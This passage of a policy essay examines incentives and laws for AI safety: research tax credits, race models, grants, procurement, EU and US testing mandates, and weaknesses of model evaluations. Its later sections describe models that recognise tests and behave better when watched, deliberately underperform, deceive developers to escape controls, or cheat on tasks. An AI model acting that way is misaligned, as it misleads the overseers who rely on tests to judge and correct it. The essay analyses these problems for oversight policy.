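Haykel, who explains the plan for the group, imagines a developer with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research. The credit is 25% of $40 million, or $10 million. A $10 million tax credit normally cuts a company's tax bill by $10 million, but Haykel subtracts the $10 million from the company's taxable income instead. At the US corporate rate of 21%, that saves only $2.1 million, about 5% of what the developer spent on the research. Congress would have to choose between a 25% subsidy and a 5% one.

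Haykel also applies the 25% to the whole $40 million, although he wants the credit to reward new investment. Subsidizing all of a developer's research costs much more than subsidizing only the increase. Suppose a developer spent $100 million on safety research last year and would spend $130 million this year without the credit, or $140 million with it.

| | Credit on the increase | Credit on all spending |
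|---|---|---|
| Spending that earns the credit | $40m | $140m |
| Cost to the government | $10m | $35m |
| Share of that cost paid for work that would have happened anyway | $7.5m | $32.5m |
| Additional research | $10m | $10m |
| Cost per additional dollar of research | $1.00 | $3.50 |

HITECH had the same problem, and by one estimate it cost about $48 million per additional adoption. Even the cheaper version of the tax credit is not a good deal, because the government could have spent the same $10 million directly on research.

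The table assumes that both versions give the developer an equally strong incentive, which overstates the effect of the credit on the increase in spending. If the developer spends an extra $10 million this year, it earns $2.5 million more credit now, but it also raises next year's baseline by $10 million and so loses $2.5 million of credit then. Its only gain is the use of $2.5 million for a year. At 10% interest, that is worth about $230,000, or 2.3% of the extra spending. A credit on all spending doesn't have this defect, provided the developer's research keeps growing.

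Both versions also reward a developer for spending unevenly. A developer that spent $120 million every year would receive no credit. If it alternated between $100 million and $140 million, it would do the same amount of research and collect $10 million every second year, or $35 million if the credit covered all spending. Congress could prevent this by fixing the baseline at what each developer spent before the law. But the industry is growing so fast that a fixed baseline would soon be far below normal spending, and the government would again be paying for work already planned.

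Developers can also claim the general research credit, which according to *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* is worth up to 20% of qualifying expenses above a base amount, or 14% under a simpler method. That credit supports both capabilities and safety research, so adding the proposed credit on top of it would make safety research cheaper relative to other research.

### Credits for customers, penalties and prizes

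*Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, a 2025 draft by the tax scholar Mirit Eyal and Arbel, goes further. It would combine a research credit with a credit for customers who buy safe AI products, tax penalties for unsafe developers, and public research funded by those penalties. Doron Narotzki of the University of Akron, who reviewed the draft, explains that the penalties would include a surcharge on companies that deploy systems with preventable risks. The government could also take back earlier tax benefits from a company whose system failed badly.

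The published version, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026), puts less weight on penalties. It lists the research credit, the customer credit and the recovery of tax benefits from unsafe developers, with the recovered money going to public safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

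In the April 2026 essay on rewards, Arbel suggests a customer tax credit of perhaps 10% on the price of certified AI services. A certified service priced at $111 would then cost the customer about the same as an uncertified one priced at $100. Any developer, foreign or domestic, that could get certified for less than the extra revenue would have reason to do so. Arbel cites the American tax breaks for efficient appliances and cars, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products.

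The customer credit would be expensive if it succeeded. It would cost $1 billion a year on $10 billion of certified sales, and once every leading developer qualified, none would have a price advantage over the others. The credit also depends entirely on the certificate. Arbel would certify resistance to deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well only to avoid correction) and the interpretability of a model's core reasoning. Nobody can yet test either reliably. The essay proposes to start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. Those updates would be much more frequent than the changes to the health record criteria were, but a certifier would have to keep up.

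Arbel also wants prizes, such as a presidential medal for about three organizations a year and a public ranking of which companies solve safety problems first. The evidence comes from two older schemes. A study for NIST estimated that the Baldrige award for business quality, which carries no money, produced benefits of about $820 for every dollar it cost. Workplaces in a voluntary federal safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but the programme admits workplaces that already have good safety records, so the gap doesn't show how much it helped. Arbel argues that companies cannot fake prestige. But developers could game a public ranking unless the organizers kept the test questions private, as Gray Swan does.

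### What has reached Congress?

In March 2025, Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Republicans to include its tax credit in that year's budget package. The package became law in July without the credit. The law did let companies deduct the cost of domestic research immediately instead of over five years, which makes both safety and capability research cheaper.

By September 2025 no tax incentive tied to AI security audits had got beyond the proposal stage, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives* (2025). Neither the 25% credit nor Eyal and Arbel's framework appears to have become a bill since. BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) describes an AI tax credit that did become a bill, but it is for businesses that train staff to use AI. The credit is 30%, up to $2,500 per employee a year.

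OpenAI has asked for a change to the general research credit. The rules exclude rented computers if the company claiming the credit is their main user, to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves. AI developers often reserve blocks of a cloud provider's capacity, which may count as main use. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supports the request because reserving a provider's machines is not the same as owning them. The request is reasonable as tax law, and it matters for safety policy because it would make computing power cheaper for research of every kind.

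### Why helping the safer company can backfire

Cheaper computing power could make a race between developers safer or more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies racing to develop a powerful AI system. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. The winner takes a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets it and every company bears a cost. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a company with a performance of 60 against a rival's 40 has a 60% chance.

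Performance (*p*) and safety (*s*) depend on the computing power spent on each:

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power the company uses for performance and safety. *A* and *B* are how productive it is at each, and *α* and *β* are how quickly the results grow with more computing power. The result *s* is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means four to one, or 80%. In the main version of the model, any company can cause the disaster, so two companies that each have an 80% chance of avoiding it have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of both avoiding it.

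The important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable. When *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the company also spends more on safety.

Suppose computing power gets cheaper and every company doubles what it spends on both purposes. Its safety odds are then multiplied by:

2^(*α* − *θβ*)

If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 1.5, the multiplier is 0.84, so the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16%. If *θ* is 0.5, they rise by 19%. The result is similar when companies in the model can also change how they split their computing power. Among identical companies, cheaper computing power reduces safety whenever *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Nobody has measured *θ* for frontier AI, so nobody knows whether granting OpenAI's tax request would increase or reduce safety.

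Subsidizing one company can also reduce overall safety, because its rivals respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster and its rival has an 80% chance, so the chance that both avoid one is 72%. The government then halves the careful company's price for computing power. That company does more work on both safety and performance, and its chance rises to 92%. But its rival is now further behind and moves resources from safety to performance, so its chance falls to 75%. The chance that both avoid a disaster drops to 69%.

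Jensen and colleagues found this pattern in many of the cases they tested where one company was only somewhat more careful than the other. In some of them, subsidising the less careful company worked better. The subsidised company gained a lead, which let it spend more on safety, while the more careful company refused to cut corners to catch up.

In the model, a subsidy to a single company helps in a few situations:

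- It is so large that rivals can barely compete, which leaves the subsidised company free to concentrate on safety.
- The company is much more careful than its rivals, in the sense of believing that safety is hard to achieve, and only the winner of the race could cause a disaster.
- Safety is fairly hard to combine with performance, and the money goes to the company that is better at producing performance. Helping the weaker one would make the race closer. When the conflict is severe enough, though, paying nobody is safest.

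A subsidy large enough for the first case would amount to the government choosing a monopolist. It would also fail if the company wanted a more capable system for its own sake, because the company would keep racing even without competitors.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer at selected values, so they describe these results as robust observations, not proofs. The subsidy in the model also covers all of a company's computing power. A credit for safety research alone lowers the price of *X*ₛ but not of *X*ₚ, which should avoid much of the danger. But if a developer can pass off capability research as safety research, the credit becomes a general subsidy with the same danger.

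Some experimental evidence suggests that rivals respond. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their chance of losing their winnings. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis.

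The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis included each player's first move. The findings were also exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the data failed to support their planned hypotheses about risk. The players were individuals with small sums at stake, not companies with boards and lawyers.

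### Should the money go to developers or their customers?

For everyday faults, a subsidy to the developer may only replace work that its customers already do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice. The provider can train the model to be safer for everyone, and each firm can train its own copy further.

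Suppose an agency wants 100 units of safety training and the provider supplies 40, so the agency adds 60. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 60, the agency adds only 40 and the total is still 100. Under the model, subsidizing the agencies would do more in that situation. Subsidizing the provider raises the total when the agencies do no safety training themselves, which is probably closer to the position of a shop or clinic with no technical staff.

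Tsoy also compares subsidies with fines. Both increase safety training, but fines reduce companies' profits and may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies raise profits and cost public money. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers are unlikely to test for on the provider's behalf.

### What companies did with earlier research credits

Relabelling means describing existing or unrelated spending as the kind that earns a subsidy. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a scheme that cut a firm's taxes if it spent more than a set share of its sales on research. Reported research spending rose significantly, but they estimated that 24.2% of the increase was relabelled. Chen and colleagues explained in an earlier article that some firms had reported administrative costs as research.

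If the developer in the earlier example relabelled spending as freely, about $34 million of its reported $140 million would not be safety research, more than three times the additional work that the credit bought. The eight qualifying fields are so broad that the developer could do this without lying, for example by reclassifying a team that already works on data privacy.

Arbel calls the difficulty of separating safety research from capability research the most serious objection to the credit. One reply is that Eyal and Arbel's framework includes attestation and audits, though HITECH showed that an attestation is weak evidence when hardly anyone checks it. The other is that AI companies already have every reason to spend on capabilities, so it would make no economic sense for them to risk their reputations by scheming to divert a modest subsidy. This second reply is fairly persuasive about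 elaborate schemes but less so about relabelling, because a company can redescribe work it was already doing without diverting any money.

Requiring companies to publish their findings, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, would be a better check. Outside researchers could see whether a company that claimed $140 million of safety research had produced close to that much. But a developer that publishes a valuable technique gives it to its rivals, and a 25% credit may not make up for that. Arbel suggests patents that would require the inventor to license safety techniques to everyone at modest rates.

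The Chinese scheme still had value despite the relabelling. Chen and colleagues estimated that doubling a firm's research would raise its productivity by 9%, and that even modest benefits to other firms would justify the policy. They also found that where relabelling is common, schemes with a threshold work better than ordinary credits. A credit that covers all of a developer's spending, but only if the total exceeds last year's, has such a threshold. In the earlier example, the developer would get nothing for spending exactly $100 million and about $25 million for spending slightly more, which gives it a strong reason to pass the threshold, whether by spending more or by relabelling.

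British evidence is more encouraging. In 2008 Britain raised the size limit for its more generous research tax relief, so some medium-sized firms qualified for the first time. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared firms just below and above the new limit, which should have been alike in most other ways. The relief increased research and patents for up to seven years. According to NBER's *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2016), a summary of an earlier version, small and medium-sized firms doubled their research spending and patented 60% more. Relabelling can't easily explain the patents, because a firm can't get a patent just by reclassifying other spending as research.

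The earlier version put the price elasticity at about 2.6, meaning that a 1% fall in the cost of research led to roughly 2.6% more research. If a frontier developer responded that strongly, a 25% credit would raise its spending on safety research from $130 million to about $275 million. A credit on the increase would cost $44 million for $145 million of additional research, or 30 cents per additional dollar. The original example's cost of $1 per additional dollar assumes a response a tenth as strong.

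The weaker response seems more realistic for frontier developers. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that firms short of finance drove the large effects in Britain. Those firms wanted to do research they could not pay for, a situation much more typical of a start-up that makes testing tools than of Google. But many start-ups make no taxable profit, so they would benefit only if the government paid the credit in cash or let them sell it. Haykel mentions both possibilities.

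Safety research could also become more expensive. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much of the US government's research spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, because salaries make up most research spending and the number of qualified people changes slowly. He thought the usual estimates of what such policies achieve might be 30% to 50% too high. If a third of the extra $10 million in the example went to raises for the same researchers, the government would get about $6.7 million of additional work. Developers might also hire people away from universities and public institutes, which would look like growth in the developers' accounts. Higher pay eventually attracts newcomers, so the problem should shrink over a ten-year scheme.

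A developer could spend the money on computing power instead of people, but that may not help much either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a company should divide its computing power and finds that extra computing power for safety helps relatively little when much safety progress happens without it. Slowing capability research then helps more, because it allows more time for that progress.

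### Are orphan drugs a good precedent?

The tax credit for rare-disease drugs, Arbel's main precedent, comes from the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Regulators have since approved hundreds of these drugs.

Drug companies, like leading AI developers, were not short of money, but the comparison is weak in other respects. A drug company claims the credit for trials of a specific drug that regulators have agreed is for a rare disease, and the trials lead to a decision on whether the drug works. Safety research has no equivalent process. Narotzki reports that Eyal and Arbel accept this. They would start with broad spending categories that an auditor can verify, then refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

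The Act also gave each approved drug seven years without competition from the same drug for the same disease. Companies could charge high prices during that time, so the new treatments can't all be attributed to the tax credit. An AI developer that learned to detect deception inside a model would have no such protected market, though Arbel's licensing idea would create a small one.

### Grants and free software

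The usual argument for public grants is that they fund work companies cannot profit from. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that grants suit exploratory safety research well, because the costs come at the start and much of the benefit goes to others. The government chooses the project before awarding a grant, so a company has less room to relabel other work as safety research. Grants can also reach universities and nonprofits, which pay too little corporate tax to benefit from an ordinary tax credit.

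In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that offers researchers grants and computing power. It began with about £15 million from the government and partners, including Anthropic. That is a tiny fraction of what developers spend, but a grant to a university can pay for work that no developer would choose to do. The weakness of such grants is that outside researchers usually can't study a company's unreleased models or internal systems, where some of the most dangerous behaviour would first appear.

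The institute also gives away Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations that it released in 2024. Each additional user costs the institute almost nothing, and a small company that could not build its own test system can use Inspect instead. Shared software also makes it easier for one organization to repeat another's test, which helps with the lack of agreed measures. Some developers will use Inspect only to replace tools they already had, so the number of downloads would overstate how much testing it adds.

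### The government as a customer

Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could reward safety without a new subsidy. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" under which developers with strong safety practices would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. The charter is modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines partly by promising to buy them. A contract can also cover things that a research credit misses, such as requiring the supplier to log everything an AI agent does on the agency's systems, and the agency could check those logs.

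A government can also use its purchasing power against a developer's safety terms. Early in 2026, the US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to drop them, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of defence work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

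Arbel cites the dispute as proof that federal contracts matter even to a leading developer. The dispute also points to a risk in the charter, because the officials who decide which developers deserve priority may want fewer restrictions. However, the dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about testing or record-keeping, and a military buyer might well want more of both. Congress could reduce the risk by writing the safety conditions into law, so that a department could not negotiate them away.

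## Can the law make developers test their models, and can the tests be trusted?

Unlike a government contract, a mandate binds all developers, including those that don't want the government's business. It can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of delaying a release for testing, because rivals have to delay theirs too. The European Union and California already have laws on testing AI models, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

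### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, get access to models for its own tests, order corrections and impose fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm WSGR.

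The Act leaves the details of testing to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with test results and their reasons for thinking the risk is acceptable. They normally have outside evaluators test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also have to guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests. Most leading American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

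California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less direct. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, and must follow it. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarizing the test results and any part outside evaluators played. The developer chooses the tests and the limits, so a developer with an undemanding framework can comply easily.

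In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence, because companies have most of the technical knowledge and a government that writes detailed rules too early may entrench bad ones. But they think California must get better at checking what companies tell it. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

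| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August | In force since January | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Main duty | Test the model and reduce the risks | Publish a framework, follow it and report results | Similar to California's |
| Who enforces it | AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
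| Largest fine | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, or $3m for a repeat violation |

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. In the earlier example, a developer that tested for an extra month while its rivals did not would lose $70 million ($120 million in testing and delay, less $50 million saved). A $1 million fine would not change its decision even if California were certain to catch it. If the developer had a worldwide turnover of $30 billion, the EU could fine it up to $900 million, so a one-in-twelve chance of the full fine would outweigh the $70 million loss.

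That chance depends on the AI Office's staff. Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the delay doesn't affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

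### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were before the House and Senate by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally on board. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the July version, in which a developer's duties grew with its size:

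| Developer | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50m and at least $1bn spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn spent | Retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

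An auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework, while a verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter's article in the Washington Examiner, compares the verifier's job to an independent crash test. But a car crash test has a numerical standard, whereas under the July version safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree about the same results, because they would have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic.

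A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. Breaking the testing rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, and defying a suspension up to $10 million. At $1 million a day, the developer in the example would have to stay in breach for 70 days before the penalties exceeded its savings from skipping the test.

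The other two bills are newer and stricter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the verification. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the public or the developer's own staff could use them.

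| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or verifies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developer needs approval | Commerce secretary can block release |
| Sponsors | Democratic | Democratic | Both parties |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest because it would require models to meet government safety standards, whereas FRONTIER sets no binding federal standards. SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. They mainly object that most of SAFE's measures would not start for 18 months. A law that starts slowly could face a new Congress before anyone has tested it, much as HTI-1's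 model cards faced a new administration.

Other plans overlap with these. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles from Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. California legislators introduced several bills on December 7. One of them, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), would put outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports both bills, reports in *RTFB* that a second, SB 27, would set minimum spending on safety and security. A spending minimum, like a tax credit, would give developers a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

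### Private verifiers or government evaluators?

Supporters argue that private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than an official test can. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, praises FRONTIER for licensing competing verifiers, which could improve their methods, and for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work is poor.

Competition among verifiers can reward leniency, because under the July version each developer would hire its own. If ten honest verifiers differ in how cautious they are, a developer can pick the least cautious, and the other nine learn that caution loses customers. The bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on the verifiers' independence, which might expose the problem but would not remove it. The regulator could remove it by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a fee on the whole industry.

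Government evaluators would not depend on developers for business. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests, in comments on a similar proposal, that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. But it warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools for keeping up with every release.

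The number of people needed may be manageable. If five developers each released six models a year and a team took four weeks to test each one, testing would take 120 team-weeks a year, or about three full-time teams. These numbers are invented, and testing every model that a developer uses internally could multiply the work several times. Hiring the testers may be harder than funding their posts, since the government would be competing with AI companies for the same specialists.

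A new agency also has to be set up before it can act. One critique of the July bill is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. HITECH, by contrast, could rely on ONC, which was already five years old.

### Have the laws changed what developers do?

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a safety report until the following month. That would now be illegal, because SB 53 requires the report by the time of release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 would not necessarily prevent that, because the rule does not cover models trained with less computing power than the threshold.

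So far, the laws seem to have mostly changed what developers publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks and published test results before any law required them to. By July 2026, the EU's duties had applied for almost a year and SB 53 for six months, yet the Future of Life Institute's experts still found hardly any independent reviews of companies' tests and no controlled trials. Developers may have done more than the experts found, since reports under the EU code go to the AI Office and the public may not see them.

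Practices changed more in the following months, when Anthropic gave METR deep access and published a controlled trial. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

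Having auditors at all six companies would change what the companies do, not just what they publicize, but no US law in force required it. The companies may have been responding to the summer's security incidents, the White House, or the prospect of stricter laws. OpenAI had by then endorsed the third-party reviews that the FRONTIER Act would require, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer that already pays for outside testing has good reason to want its rivals to pay for it too.

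Researchers can't separate these causes as they did for hospitals, because there are too few companies and no comparable group exempt from the laws. They could make a narrower comparison between types of risk at the same companies. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, but not everyday ones, such as bad medical advice. If the companies' reports improved faster on catastrophic risks than on everyday ones after January 2026, the law would be a likely cause. Newer models would be another, because they also gave companies more reason to worry about catastrophes.

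In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had rated as high-risk for cyberattacks, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if such a model could also work by itself for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

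Any law that enforces a company's own rules gives the company a reason to keep them vague, because a precise promise is easier to break. Several developers loosened their frameworks in 2025 and 2026, though competition explains that at least as well as this incentive does. SB 53 partly counters the incentive by requiring a company to publish and explain any important change to its framework.

### Training for the test

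A developer may run every required test and still learn little when its model passes. A model that has never seen a test's answers can still do well if the developer trains it on many similar tasks. Its score then rises faster than its behaviour improves outside the test.

Tests for dangerous abilities have a different weakness, because a low score is the good result. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a biology test even though it still has the knowledge, and a determined user may find a way around the refusals. To measure the ability itself, evaluators need a version of the model without the refusals, which usually only the developer can supply.

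A developer can also choose which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the study.

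If all 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A regulator that sees only a developer's final report could be misled in the same way, because the developer may have run a safety test in several ways and reported only the most flattering result. Regulators could require developers to register their tests in advance and report every run.

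### Models that recognise a test

Even a test the model has not seen before can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's audit linked this awareness to Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of transcripts.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well when it does. The test will then show a rate of misbehaviour of:

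observed rate = *m* × (1 − *r*)

If *m* is 10% and *r* is 43%, the test shows 5.7%. If the next model recognises 90% of tests and *m* stays at 10%, the test shows 1%. The developer would report a large improvement in safety, although users would see no change.

A real model may recognise a test and misbehave anyway, or misbehave because it thinks nothing is at stake. Nobody outside Anthropic can correct Mythos 5.2's scores without a good estimate of how its awareness of being tested changed its behaviour.

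The American proposals differ on when deception by a model counts as a critical safety incident. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls, though the state laws include them. The July version of FRONTIER added these cases, but only outside a designed evaluation. That exception makes sense for tests meant to provoke deception, since developers would otherwise have to report every successful test. But it also means that a developer could see a model deceive its testers and not have to report it as an incident.

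### When a safety score measures ability

Ren and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They combined many models' results on standard capability tests into a single score, then compared it with the models' safety benchmark scores. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability. A correlation of 0.8, for example, would mean that capability accounts for 64% of the variation between models (0.8²). A law that required a minimum score on such a benchmark would mostly be requiring a more capable model, which may be more dangerous.

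The models studied are long out of date, but regulators could check any benchmark for correlation with capability before writing it into a rule. Newer tests, such as Gray Swan's cheating test, often measure how a model behaves instead of what it knows. Gray Swan's results for 20 models would be enough for a rough comparison with capability. If the correlation were strong, developers should get no special credit for reductions in cheating, but the test would still be useful because users benefit when agents stop cheating for any reason.

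### Making tests harder to game

Keeping test questions secret and changing them often would deal with the simplest kind of cheating. eClinicalWorks allegedly cheated this way by preparing its software for the 16 drug codes it knew would be tested. A 2025 bill would have required the Energy Department to test models with attacks at least as strong as those expected from real attackers, and to use blind evaluations where feasible, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Refusing to take part would have cost developers at least $1 million a day.

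When test questions are secret, outside scientists can't check them, and a developer that fails has trouble contesting the result. The questions can still leak if the evaluator has to send them to the developer's computers, which is why Google DeepMind avoided logging outside evaluators' prompts for one of its models. A model can also recognise a secret test from details such as an invented company or an oddly convenient password. Tests built from real tasks are harder to recognise.

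Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than those who only send questions to a finished model. They can examine earlier versions, ask for one without refusals, question the engineers, and find out which tests the developer ran but didn't report. But evaluators who share an office with a developer for years may start to see things its way, or hope for a job there. Rotating them and having them report directly to the regulator would help. SAFE's evaluators would work for the government, so they would at least not depend on the company for their salaries.

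Some faults are too rare to find before release. If an agent does something destructive once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of triggering it. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, it will happen about ten times a day. Regulators could therefore require developers to check samples of real use after release, much as the Leapfrog test checks the drug-ordering systems that hospitals have installed. Such checks work for harms like deleted files but come too late for a biological attack, so tests before release, though imperfect, still matter most for the worst risks.

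Many of these tricks are visible only to employees. SB 53 protects employees who report a danger if their job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer in another department may not qualify. The EU has set up new tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the June draft in Congress included whistleblower provisions from an earlier bill.

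Protecting whistleblowers gives them less reason to report than the rewards paid for exposing cheating on health records. Brendan Delaney received about $30 million for reporting eClinicalWorks. Even if SB 53 paid whistleblowers a fifth of the fine, an employee who exposed one violation would get at most $200,000, which is poor compensation for risking a career at a frontier developer. A fifth of a $900 million fine would be $180 million. Large fines and rewards therefore work better together than alone, though large rewards also attract weak complaints that somebody has to investigate.

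### The case against mandates

An audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but less than 0.02% for one that earns $30 billion. This is a good argument for exempting small companies, which the American laws and bills mostly do. The July version of FRONTIER would have required audits from companies with revenue of just over $50 million, and the same audit would take almost 10% of that. But the requirement would have covered only companies that also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so the audit would come to no more than 1.5% of their AI spending.

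Exemptions create another problem because they rest on the assumption that danger increases with size. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model today may miss some later. The July version let the regulator raise FRONTIER's thresholds but, according to the sponsors' summary, gave it no power to lower them.

Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in each state. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating, and argues for a single federal law instead. The cost is probably modest so far because New York's law resembles California's, but it would grow if other states required different tests of the same model.

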